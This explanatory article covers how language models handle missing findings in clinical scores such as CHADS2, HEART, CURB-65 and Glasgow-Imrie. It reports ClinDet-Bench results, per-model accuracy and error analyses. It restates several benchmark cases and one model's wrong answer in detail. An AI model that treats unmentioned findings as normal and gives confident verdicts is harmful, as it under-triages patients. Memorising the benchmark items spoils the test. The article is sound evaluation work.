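# How language models assume missing clinical findings and give verdicts the record does not support

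## What is a clinical score, and what does a missing finding do to it?

When asked whether a patient meets the threshold of a clinical score, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) often treats findings missing from the record as normal and answers "met" or "not met" when the record supports neither.

A clinical score is a rule that gives points for listed findings about a patient and adds them up. The findings may be diagnoses, symptoms, measurements or the patient's age. When the total reaches a threshold, the verdict changes, for example from low risk to high, and the treatment often changes with it.

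CHADS2, one of the simpler scores, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), an age of 75 or over and diabetes add 1 point each, and an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage whose symptoms pass) adds 2. The total ranges from 0 to 6, and a score of 2 or more means high risk. Current guidelines use successors such as CHA2DS2-VASc, which has more items but works in the same way.

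*Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage, Waterman and colleagues, 2001) introduced the score and tested it on 1,733 Medicare patients with atrial fibrillation, aged 65 to 95, who had left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. The stroke rate per 100 patient-years was 1.9 at a total of 0, 2.8 at 1, 4.0 at 2 and 12.5 at 5, and each further point multiplied it by about 1.5. The rates at the top of the scale are rough because the study recorded only 94 strokes. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends oral anticoagulation (tablets that hinder clotting) at 2 points or more on either score, along with an assessment of the patient's risk of bleeding, which the tablets increase. The stroke rate rises gradually through that threshold, but a doctor has to either prescribe or not, so the side of the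 threshold a patient falls on usually matters more to them than the exact total. Vera Zúñiga makes this point about clinical scores in general in *Unknown is not normal* (2026).

### Present, absent and not mentioned

A record may document a finding such as diabetes as present ("type 2 diabetes, on metformin"), document it as absent ("no history of diabetes"), or not mention it. Only the first two cases determine how many points the item gets. In the third, diabetes is a missing finding, meaning an input to the score that the record reports neither as present nor as absent.

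The score has no place for this third state. CHADS2 gives diabetes a 1 or a 0, so anyone who wants a single total from an incomplete record has to fill in a value for each missing item. Statisticians call this imputation, or normal-value imputation when the value filled in is "normal" or "absent". Normal-value imputation is easy to do without noticing, because an item nobody has mentioned and an item a doctor has ruled out both add nothing to the total. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, gives the example of hemoptysis (coughing up blood), which counts towards scores for a clot in the lung. A note that doesn't mention hemoptysis leaves open whether the patient has it.

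Records can omit a disease that the patient has, and for diabetes, blood tests are a fairly direct way to check how often. Clinicians enter a patient's diagnoses as codes in a part of the electronic record called the problem list. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) cite their earlier comparison of these lists at ten institutions. Among patients who had diabetes by laboratory criteria, 99.4% had it on the list at the best institution and 60.2% at the worst. In one hospital network, the lists included 61.9% of diabetes cases and 50.7% of hypertension cases.

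The trial covered three of the five CHADS2 items. At four American healthcare systems, the researchers' algorithms searched drugs, laboratory results, procedures and visit codes for diseases that patients probably had but that their problem lists lacked. Clinicians who received no alerts about these gaps filled in 2.6% of the 79,358 that the algorithms found for hypertension, 0.6% of the 15,197 for congestive heart failure and 1.0% of the 7,962 for stroke. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps were probably false alarms, though they had tuned the algorithms to avoid them.

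These numbers give the share of diabetic patients whose problem list omits diabetes. A free-text note may still name the disease, so someone reading the whole record would miss fewer cases. The chance that a patient with no diabetes entry has the disease is a different quantity. It depends on how common diabetes is among the patients in question and will usually be much smaller, but it is not zero, so a missing entry does not rule out diabetes.

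Some records suggest a finding without stating it. Wright and colleagues describe a patient who takes metformin and has an HbA1c of 9.2%, which suggests persistently high blood sugar. Their software inferred diabetes from these two facts. Vera Zúñiga was more cautious when a medication was the only evidence of a disease, and accepted both "present" and "unknown" as correct readings of the note.

### The score range

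A missing finding does not always prevent a verdict. To see whether it does, one can calculate the score range, which consists of the lowest and highest totals still possible, S_min and S_max. S_min is the total when every missing finding takes the value that gives the fewest points, and S_max is the total when every missing finding takes the value that gives the most. In CHADS2 the fewest points an item can give is always 0, so S_min is the sum of the documented points, and S_max is that sum plus the full points of every missing item.

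Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, a test of language models on incomplete patient cases, compare this range with the threshold, T:

- If S_min ≥ T, the verdict is "met", whatever the missing findings are.
- If S_max < T, the verdict is "not met", whatever the missing findings are.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the missing findings decide the verdict, and the right answer is "unable to determine".

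Cases of the first two kinds are determinable, and cases of the third kind are undeterminable. If the lowest and highest possible totals give the same verdict, every total between them does too, so checking the two ends is enough. Some scores have more than one threshold. HEART, a score for chest pain, sorts patients into low risk (0 to 3), moderate risk (4 to 6) and high risk (7 or more), so a case is determinable only if all its possible totals fall in one of these bands. The rule treats all possible values of a missing finding alike, however improbable some of them are.

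Watanabe and colleagues illustrate the rule with three descriptions of one patient, a 65-year-old man who comes in with palpitations and turns out to have atrial fibrillation. His blood pressure is 132/76 and his pulse is 78 in all three. The first description is complete. It states that he has a history of hypertension and cerebral infarction (a stroke caused by a blocked vessel) and no history of diabetes or heart failure. Of these four conditions, the second description mentions only the infarction, and the third mentions none.

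| CHADS2 item | Complete | Incomplete, determinable | Incomplete, undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure (1) | absent: 0 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 |
| Hypertension (1) | present: 1 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 |
| Age 75 or over (1) | aged 65: 0 | aged 65: 0 | aged 65: 0 |
| Diabetes (1) | absent: 0 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 | not mentioned: 0 or 1 |
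| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (2) | present: 2 | present: 2 | not mentioned: 0 or 2 |
| Score range | 3 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 2 | met | met | unable to determine |

The paper gives a range of 3 to 5 for the middle version. That would be right if the hypertension from the first version still counted, but hypertension isn't in the middle version. A single reading of 132/76 can't rule it out, because a man being treated for high blood pressure may have that reading. Hypertension is therefore unknown, and by the score's own points the range starts at 2. The verdict stays the same because 2 already reaches the threshold.

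In the middle version, three of the five items are missing, but the answer is still certain because the infarction alone gives 2 points. In the last version, one more item is missing and the answer is no longer certain. The total could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and Gage and colleagues measured a stroke rate more than six times as high at 5 as at 0.

The number of missing findings is a poor guide to whether the verdict can be determined, because the effect of even one depends on the patient's other findings. When only diabetes is missing, a man with an earlier stroke and no other risk factor has a range of 2 to 3, and the verdict is "met". A man of 65 with none of the other items has a range of 0 to 1, and the verdict is "not met". If the same man also has hypertension, the range is 1 to 2, and whether he counts as high-risk depends on the missing diabetes finding.

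### The two errors

Someone who answers such questions can make two kinds of error. A premature verdict is an answer of "met" or "not met" when the case is undeterminable. An unnecessary abstention is an answer of "unable to determine" when the case is determinable.

A premature verdict can be true and still be an error of reasoning. If the man in the third description has no risk factors, "not met" is correct, but the same description would fit him equally well if he had had a stroke the year before. His total would then be 2 or more, and "not met" could leave him without an anticoagulant. Assuming "met" instead could put a man with no risk factors on a drug that makes him bleed more easily. Watanabe and colleagues cite earlier research that lists premature conclusions among the recognised causes of diagnostic error and inappropriate treatment.

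Abstaining is safe for many questions outside medicine, but in a clinic it can delay a treatment the patient needs or lead to tests whose results cannot change the decision. Under CHADS2, the man with the documented infarction would gain nothing by waiting for a diabetes test before a decision about anticoagulation.

An earlier version of Watanabe and colleagues' paper illustrates this error with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn on five items with 0 to 2 points each and counts a total of 7 or more as normal. The baby is pink all over (2 points), has a heart rate of 110 (2) and cries vigorously (2), but breathes irregularly (1). The description leaves out muscle tone. The four known items already add up to 7, so the total must be between 7 and 9, and the baby counts as normal whatever its muscle tone. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, scored all four items correctly but then answered "unable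 to determine", giving the missing component as the reason.

### How the question reaches a model

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it produces answers by predicting one small piece at a time. The text a user gives it is the prompt. The plain prompt in ClinDet-Bench describes the model as an experienced clinical physician, names the score and the criterion, and includes the case description. The model must answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The prompt doesn't list the score's items or their points, so the model has to supply them from what it learned in training.

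Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to think step by step before answering, so that it writes out its intermediate working. The ICO's *Annex III*, a glossary from Britain's data protection regulator, describes it as a method for complex tasks made up of several smaller ones. It is also useful for studying missing findings. A verdict of "not met" alone does not show how the model reached it, but the written working often explicitly includes the assumption about the missing item.

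In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few solved examples of the same kind of task. Watanabe and colleagues wrote a few-shot prompt that tells the model to check each item against the description, add up the known points, work out S_min and S_max given the unknown items, and compare both with the threshold. It then gives three worked cases, all from CHA2DS2-VASc, a score they left out of the test. One describes a 72-year-old man with no history of stroke or vascular disease, and does not mention heart failure, hypertension or diabetes. His age gives him 1 point and the three missing items could add 3, so his total could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The threshold is 2, so the correct answer is "unable to determine". This prompt gives the model the determinability rule, which it has to work out unaided with the plain and step-by-step prompts.

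## How often do language models assume the missing findings and answer anyway?

In ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues gave eight language models from 2024 and 2025 a set of undeterminable cases, and the models answered "met" or "not met" in about half of them. The same models were right about 98% of the time when the descriptions were complete. These figures come from the version the researchers presented in July 2026, which has twice as many cases as their earlier preprint.

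### How the test works

The test uses 16 scores, including CHADS2 and the Apgar score, that appear in clinical guidelines and have a clear threshold. Others in the set estimate the severity of pneumonia or pancreatitis, the likelihood of appendicitis, or the risk of bleeding.

A physician with ten years of clinical experience wrote the cases, starting each score with complete descriptions, which covered every item, and then removing information bit by bit. Most scores have twelve cases: four complete, four incomplete but determinable, and four undeterminable. Two scores with a threshold of 1 point have only ten, because it was hard to construct incomplete but determinable cases for them. Of the 188 cases, 64 are complete, 60 are incomplete but determinable, and 64 are undeterminable. A model that always gave the same answer, whether "met", "not met" or "unable to determine", would be right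 about a third of the time.

A model might fail a case because it doesn't know how the score works, so Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to describe each score with its items and points, and the physician graded the descriptions. OpenAI's o3-pro described all 16 scores correctly, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described 11, and the average was 14. The researchers then counted a model's verdicts only for the scores it had described correctly, so the number of undeterminable cases per model ranges from 44 for Llama 4 Maverick to 64 for o3-pro. Counting the verdicts for all 16 scores instead changes no model's overall accuracy by more than 0.02.

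Each model answered each case once with the plain prompt and once with the step-by-step prompt. The researchers also tried three possible remedies: a prompt that urges caution, the few-shot prompt, and a round in which the models checked their own answers.

### Accuracy by model

The table shows the share of correct answers. A figure of 0.60 in the last two columns means the model gave premature verdicts on 40% of the undeterminable cases. The bottom row combines all the responses and is calculated from the published accuracies and the number of cases per model.

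| Model | Complete, plain | Complete, step by step | Incomplete but determinable, plain | Incomplete but determinable, step by step | Undeterminable, plain | Undeterminable, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| o3-pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
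| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| All models | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The models gave a premature verdict in 241 of 452 responses to undeterminable cases (53%) with the plain prompt, and in 216 of 452 (48%) with the step-by-step prompt. They did much better when the verdict was still determinable despite gaps in the record, answering 88% correctly with either prompt.

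A model can do well on undeterminable cases either by recognising them or by abstaining readily whenever something is missing. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest accuracy on undeterminable cases, but with the step-by-step prompt it got about a quarter of the determinable ones wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 separated the two kinds of case better than any other model tested. With the plain prompt, it abstained on 60% of the undeterminable cases and on at most 5% of the incomplete but determinable ones.

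With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "unable to determine" in only 5 of 56 undeterminable cases. It also got 5 of 52 incomplete but determinable cases wrong. Those errors may all have been abstentions, in which case it abstained about as often when the answer was certain.

Thinking step by step helped GPT-5.2 far more than the other models. Its correct answers on undeterminable cases rose from 5 to 21, which accounts for 16 of the 25 additional correct answers across all eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained two, Gemini 3 Pro stayed the same, and o3-pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse.

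The likely reason is GPT-5.2's default reasoning setting. Many recent models can reason before giving the visible answer, and developers choose how much. GPT-5.2 does none by default, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*. The guide advises developers who keep this default to encourage the model to outline its steps. Watanabe and colleagues changed only the temperature, so GPT-5.2 probably answered the plain prompt without reasoning first, and 0.09 is a poor guide to what it could do with more reasoning. However, OpenAI's o3 models always reason before answering, and o3-pro still gave premature verdicts on about six in ten undeterminable cases with either prompt.

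Watanabe and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which models that give fewer premature verdicts abstain more often when they shouldn't. They compared accuracy on undeterminable and determinable incomplete cases across eight models and three prompts, using a rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises and 0 when they are unrelated. In their preprint, the correlation was −0.45 and statistically significant (p = 0.027). With twice as many cases, it weakened to −0.35 and was no longer significant (p = 0.097). The researchers still write that fewer premature conclusions "inevitably" mean more unnecessary abstention. A comparison of two models is evidence against this. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar accuracy on undeterminable cases (0.65 and 0.63), but Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate on determinable ones (0.96, compared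 with 0.77 for GPT-4o).

Small differences between models in the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.60 is 36 correct answers out of 60, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.71. When the researchers doubled the number of cases, six of the eight models' scores on undeterminable cases with the step-by-step prompt changed by 0.05 or less, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.73 to 0.62 and GPT-5.2 from 0.57 to 0.38. The overall figure fell only slightly, from 0.55 in the preprint to 0.52 in the final version.

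### What kind of errors the models made

A premature verdict could come from bad arithmetic or a misremembered threshold as well as from an assumed value. To find out which, the physician read the working in the models' wrong answers to the step-by-step prompt and sorted 245 errors into three groups:

- In 186 (75.9%), the error was imputation: the model filled in a plausible value and reached a definite conclusion from it.
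- In 41 (16.7%), the model treated the gap itself as decisive. It either abstained because an item was missing, as GPT-5.2 did with the newborn's muscle tone, or chose the more severe verdict as a precaution.
- The remaining 18 (7.3%) included mistakes in adding up the points or comparing the total with the threshold.

The first group covers any plausible value that a model assumed, not just normal ones. The researchers don't count assumed normal values separately, but they say the most common errors were cases in which a model treated an unmentioned finding as absent.

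Nearly all the imputation errors must have occurred in undeterminable cases, because in a determinable case an assumed value cannot make the answer wrong unless the model also makes another mistake. The preprint's counts are consistent with this. Its accuracy figures imply 102 premature verdicts with the step-by-step prompt, and the physician classified the same number of errors as imputation. In the larger version, if all 186 imputation errors occurred in the 452 responses to undeterminable cases, the models assumed a value and drew an unsupported verdict from it in about 41% of those responses.

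That estimate is uncertain because the published totals don't agree. The main text gives 245 errors in 666 responses (37%). The appendix tables add up to 1,057 correct answers in 1,332 responses to the step-by-step prompt, which leaves 275 errors (21%). The figure of 666 was probably carried over from the preprint, whose tables add up to that number, but that wouldn't explain why the physician's classification contains 30 fewer errors than the appendix tables.

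The discrepancy does not change the main finding. Imputation's share would fall to 68% if none of the 30 unclassified errors were imputation, and rise to 79% if all of them were.

The classification for the plain prompt is missing more errors. It covers 147, but the accuracy figures imply 302. Among the 126 classified errors where the model wrote out some reasoning, 91 (72%) were imputation, so the pattern is similar in this subset.

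The error count also understates how often models assume values, because the physician examined only wrong answers. In the CHADS2 example, the record of the man with the earlier cerebral infarction does not mention heart failure, hypertension or diabetes. A model that assumes he has none of them reaches a total of 2 and correctly answers "met". If the record also left out the infarction, the same kind of assumption would produce a premature verdict. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that some correct answers may rest on flawed reasoning, but they did not measure how many.

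### Longer scores are harder

With the step-by-step prompt, the models correctly abstained much less often on scores with more items. For the 12 scores with five items or fewer, they abstained in 59% of undeterminable cases (199 of 336 responses). For the four scores with eight or nine items, they did so in 32% (37 of 116). These four are the Alvarado score for appendicitis, the Glasgow-Imrie score for pancreatitis, the Blatchford score for bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of bleeding in people with atrial fibrillation. On incomplete but determinable cases, the results were almost the same, at 0.87 for the shorter scores and 0.89 for the longer ones.

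Watanabe and colleagues conclude that undeterminable cases are harder for a model to recognise when it has to consider more items together. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The 116 responses for longer scores come from only 16 cases, each answered by up to eight models. If a case makes a particular assumption likely, several models may make the same mistake, and the statistical test counts each mistake as independent evidence. The four longer scores also differ from the others in subject and in the kind of findings they use, so a fairer test of length would compare long and short versions of the same score.

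The researchers also compared scores by their margin, meaning the number of possible totals on whichever side of the threshold has fewer. For CHADS2, that is the low-risk side, which has two totals, 0 and 1. Eleven scores had a narrow margin and five had a wide one. The margin had no clear effect on accuracy in undeterminable cases. In incomplete but determinable cases, accuracy was 0.91 for narrow margins and 0.80 for wide ones, so models abstained unnecessarily more often when the margin was wide.

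### How far the results reach

A premature-verdict rate of about 50% does not mean that a model would misjudge half of all patients. The researchers deliberately made a third of the cases undeterminable, and none of the 188 descriptions was written in the course of treating a patient. The rate in a hospital would depend on how often real records leave a score undecided and on how those records are written.

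One physician wrote the cases, set the correct answers, marked the models' descriptions of the scores and classified the errors. Relying on one person matters little for the correct answers, because anyone can check them by adding up the points. Classifying the errors takes more judgement, and a second reader might have disagreed about which were assumed values and which were precautionary verdicts.

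The test also had no human comparison group. Watanabe and colleagues argue that it didn't need one because the answers follow from fixed rules, so human performance is "theoretically 100%". But that figure assumes a person who applies the rules without error. Doctors who fill in a clinical score from memory on a busy ward may also count an unmentioned finding as absent, and ClinDet-Bench cannot show whether they do so more or less often than the models.

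Each answer also depends partly on chance. The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1.0 throughout. Each model answered each case once per prompt, so we can't tell from the data how many verdicts would change if the models answered again.

The three-way answer format may overstate or understate how often models give premature verdicts. A doctor could give a more useful reply, such as "not high-risk on the present findings, but check for an earlier stroke", and some models might have done the same had the format allowed it. But every prompt also offered "unable to determine" as an option, which hints that the information may be insufficient. Ordinary questions from doctors and patients usually contain no such hint, so models may give premature verdicts more often in practice than they did here.

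### Newer models

The models tested on ClinDet-Bench are now old. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for instance, recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding tasks. No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) covers more recent systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, but it tests whether they gather the necessary history and take the required clinical actions, not whether they assume missing values.

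*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same team, is the closest thing to a rerun. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three Qwen models on pairs of cases from 15 clinical scores. Both cases in a pair have missing findings, but the recorded findings determine the result in only one, and the model has to pick that case. A model that chose at random would be wrong half the time.

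In one pair, both patients have atrial fibrillation and the score is CHADS2. The first patient is 80 years old, has heart failure and does not have diabetes. Age and heart failure already give 2 points, so this case is determinable even though the description omits hypertension and stroke. The second patient has hypertension but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the description omits age and stroke. The total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so this case is undeterminable.

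The researchers then added one relevant finding to the undeterminable case without making it determinable. In the example, they added that the second patient was 68, so the total is either 1 or 3, depending on stroke history. The first description is still the right choice, even though it covers only three of the five items and the second now covers four. The table shows the share of wrong choices before and after such additions, with reasoning off and at the highest level tested.

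| Model | Reasoning off, original pairs | Reasoning off, finding added | Highest reasoning, original pairs | Highest reasoning, finding added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.342 | 0.525 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.342 | 0.492 | 0.100 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.200 | 0.292 |

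Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong in about a third of the original pairs. A low level of reasoning cut its error rate to 6.7%, and at the highest level it was wrong in 2 of 120 pairs.

The added finding increased the errors of every model in both settings, which suggests that the models partly use the number of relevant findings to judge whether a case is determinable. The researchers call this factor coverage bias. To check whether the models were just drawn to the longer description, the researchers instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one about osteoarthritis in the patient's mother. This sentence made the models less likely to choose the longer case when they answered without reasoning, the opposite of a relevant finding's effect. For GPT-5.5 with maximum reasoning, the effect of a relevant finding was small enough to be due to chance.

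This bias affects how to read the original ClinDet-Bench results, because the physician made cases undeterminable by removing findings. Watanabe and colleagues point out that these cases therefore tend to contain fewer findings than the determinable ones. A model could get some of them right based only on how sparse the description is, without working out the score range. Such a model might be less accurate on records that contain many relevant findings but lack the decisive one.

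GPT-5.5's low error rate also doesn't show that it would avoid premature verdicts. In the pair test, the prompt states that one of two cases has sufficient information, and the model has to pick which one. In ClinDet-Bench, the prompt requests a verdict on one patient and leaves the model to consider whether the information is sufficient. A model may be able to check this when asked and still skip the check when the question is only whether the patient is at high risk. The researchers have not tested whether the bias also appears when a model judges a single case.

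## How does an assumed normal value change the verdict?

Watanabe and colleagues publish two of the models' wrong answers in full, including the working. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gives a premature verdict on a man with acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. The working shows where the model makes the assumption.

### Pancreatitis with four blood tests missing

The man is 46 and has abdominal pain, and a CT scan has confirmed pancreatitis. The question in the prompt is whether it is severe according to the Glasgow-Imrie score, which gives 1 point for each of eight abnormal findings. A total of 3 or more means severe pancreatitis, and doctors usually monitor these patients more closely, often in intensive care. The table uses the cut-offs that Gemini 3 Pro listed in its answer.

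| Item | Scores 1 point if | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in arterial blood | below 60 mmHg | 78 | 0 |
| Age | over 55 | 46 | 0 |
| White blood cells | over 15,000 per µL | 14,200 | 0 |
| Glucose | over 180 mg/dL | 120 | 0 |
| Calcium | below 8.0 mg/dL | missing | 0 or 1 |
| Urea nitrogen | over 44 mg/dL | missing | 0 or 1 |
| LDH (an enzyme that damaged cells release) | over 600 IU/L | missing | 0 or 1 |
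| Albumin (the main protein in blood plasma) | below 3.2 g/dL | missing | 0 or 1 |

The score range is 0 to 4, so the right answer is "unable to determine".

Gemini 3 Pro reasons correctly almost to the end. It scores the four documented items at 0, lists the four missing tests, and calculates that the patient would count as severe only if at least three of the four missing results were abnormal. Nothing in the record rules this out, so the record cannot establish whether his case is severe. But the model then points out that the documented indicators are negative and concludes that the criteria for severity "are not met based on the provided description".

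At this step, the model treats "unlikely" as "no". To determine whether the case is determinable, it had to check whether three of the missing results could be abnormal. It instead assessed whether they were likely to be abnormal, took the four normal findings as evidence that they weren't, and gave its verdict as if that were certain. The word "unlikely" doesn't appear in the model's working. Watanabe and colleagues infer it, which seems fair because the documented findings had already been scored and could only matter again as evidence about the missing ones.

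The strength of that evidence depends on probabilities, which the score range leaves out. The description also contains some evidence on the other side. The man's dry mouth, heart rate of 112 and blood pressure of 100/60 all fit fluid loss, which tends to raise urea. Gemini 3 Pro mentions the fast heart rate but does not connect it with the missing urea result.

The researchers describe the error as "effectively imputing normal values", but "not met" is correct as long as at least two of the four missing results are normal. If each result can be normal or abnormal, there are 16 combinations. The verdict is correct in 11 of them, and in the other five the man has severe pancreatitis by the score. (These combinations are not equally probable, so 11 in 16 is not the chance that the verdict is right.) It is more plausible that at least two results were normal than that all four were, but the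 record doesn't establish either.

A doctor who reads "not met" will probably take it to mean that the pancreatitis isn't severe. The qualification "based on the provided description" can be read as limiting the answer to the claim that the findings so far don't add up to 3, but that would also be true of a record with no test results, and the prompt offered "unable to determine" for this weaker claim. The missing results were also easy to get, since all four come from ordinary blood tests. The model described the score as covering the first 48 hours after admission, and the tests in the description come from the first 24.

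### Chest pain with troponin missing

Four missing tests left the verdict open in the pancreatitis case, but a single missing test can be enough, depending on how many points the patient already has. Vera Zúñiga illustrates this with the HEART score for chest pain, which gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. *HEART Score*, a page on the emergency medicine wiki WikEM, gives 0 points for a troponin within the normal limit, 1 for a level up to three times the limit, and 2 for anything higher.

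A 55-year-old man (1 point) has only one risk factor, high blood pressure (1 point). His ECG is normal and his account of the pain is only slightly suspicious, so he has 2 points before troponin. If the troponin result is missing, his total could be 2, 3 or 4. Assuming a normal result gives 2, which is low risk, but a result in the highest band would give 4, which is moderate risk.

These two verdicts lead to different care. A patient with a total of 3 or less can go home without further provocative testing, such as an exercise test, according to *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*. For a total of 4 to 6, WikEM recommends admission, repeated troponin measurements and provocative testing. WikEM puts the risk of an adverse cardiac event at 2.5% in the low category and 20.3% in the moderate one. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* gives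 lower figures of 0.9% and 12% for a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery, or death within six weeks. On either set of figures, a patient in the moderate category has at least eight times the risk.

A man of 35 with none of these findings has 0 points before troponin. His total can't exceed 2, so he is in the low category whatever the troponin result. The table extends the example to every possible total of the other four items.

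| Points before troponin | Possible totals | Category if troponin is assumed normal | Results that would change the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | low | none |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | low | none |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | low | highest band only |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | low | any raised result |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | moderate | none |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | moderate | highest band only |
| 6 | 6 to 8 | moderate | any raised result |
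| 7 | 7 to 9 | high | none |
| 8 | 8 to 10 | high | none |

Assuming a normal troponin can give the wrong category in four rows and is harmless in five. Even a slightly raised troponin would move a patient with 3 points out of the low category, but not a patient with 2.

"None" in the last column means that troponin can't change the score's category, but the test can still be worth doing. If the 35-year-old had a troponin of more than three times the limit, his total would be 2 and his category low, but a doctor would still suspect a heart attack. Even when the category is settled, the score may not be a sufficient basis for sending someone home.

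The HEART score also has an item that blurs the difference between unknown and absent risk factors. WikEM's version gives 0 points for "No risk factors known". A doctor who has asked about smoking, diabetes and family history and found nothing can reasonably enter 0, but taken literally, the wording would also give 0 to a patient whom nobody asked. Vera Zúñiga avoided this by making each risk factor a separate input that can be present, absent or unknown.

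### Pneumonia with urea missing

CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, shows how much can depend on a single point. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003) introduced it with data from 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. It gives 1 point for each of the following:

- confusion
- urea above 7 mmol/L
- a respiratory rate of 30 or more per minute
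- a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a diastolic pressure of 60 or below
- an age of 65 or over

Doctors usually consider treatment at home for a total of 0 or 1 and a hospital stay for a total of 2. At 3 or more, they regard the pneumonia as severe and consider intensive care.

Suppose a woman of 72 arrives at hospital with pneumonia. She is not confused, breathes 24 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 104/58. The note has no urea result. She gets 1 point for her age and 1 for her diastolic pressure, so her total is 2 or 3, depending on her urea. A model that assumes normal urea would put her at 2, and she would probably go to an ordinary ward. If her urea is 9, her total is 3, and doctors should treat her pneumonia as severe and assess whether she needs intensive care.

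If the same woman were confused, her total would be 3 or 4, and her pneumonia would count as severe whatever her urea result. If she were clear-headed and had a blood pressure of 124/74, her total would be 1 or 2, and the missing result would determine whether she was treated at home or in hospital. Risk rises quickly around both thresholds. In the original study, 3.2% of patients with a total of 1 died within 30 days, compared with 17% of those with a total of 3. These percentages are approximate, because a 30-day mortality of 9% means fewer than a hundred deaths across all six totals.

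### Why the error is reassuring

In all three cases, the assumed normal value produced the lowest total in the score range. This is because, when points mark abnormality, a normal finding gives the fewest points an item can give. Assuming that every missing finding is normal therefore gives S_min. If the documented values are right, the true total can't be lower than S_min, so the verdict is either correct or too mild.

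The Apgar score works the other way round, because normal findings get the most points. Assuming normal values therefore gives S_max, and the true total may be the same or lower. Suppose a newborn is pink all over (2 points), cries vigorously (2), has a heart rate of 90 (1) and breathes irregularly (1), but the description leaves out muscle tone. The known items add up to 6, so the total could be from 6 to 8. Assuming normal muscle tone gives 8, which counts as normal. If the baby is limp, the true total is 6, which is below the threshold of 7.

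| What points mark | Total when missing findings are assumed normal | Where the true total can lie | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality (CHADS2, HEART, CURB-65, Glasgow-Imrie) | S_min | the same or higher | the patient seems healthier than they are |
| Health (Apgar) | S_max | the same or lower | the patient seems healthier than they are |

The totals move in opposite directions, but both errors make the patient seem healthier. The result is under-triage, or placing a patient in a lower-risk category than the true one. This is consistent with Vera Zúñiga's simulated cases. When the program received the documented facts without reading errors, practically every wrong category that came from assuming normal values was too low.

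When a model assumes that missing values are normal, its errors all go in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many patients. If it guessed the values at random, it would overestimate some patients' risk and underestimate others', and its count of high-risk patients on a ward might be roughly right. Assuming normal values can only lower that count. A hospital comparing two wards could mistake the one with less complete records for the one with healthier patients.

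The effect is clearest in PERC, a rule for ruling out a clot in the lung. A patient must meet all eight of its criteria before a doctor can rule out the clot without further tests. One criterion is that the patient has not coughed up blood. If a note documents the other seven as normal but doesn't mention coughing up blood, it doesn't show whether the patient meets the rule. A model that assumes the missing finding is normal will always conclude that no further tests are needed. If the patient has in fact coughed up blood, that verdict is wrong, because failing one criterion is enough to fail the rule.

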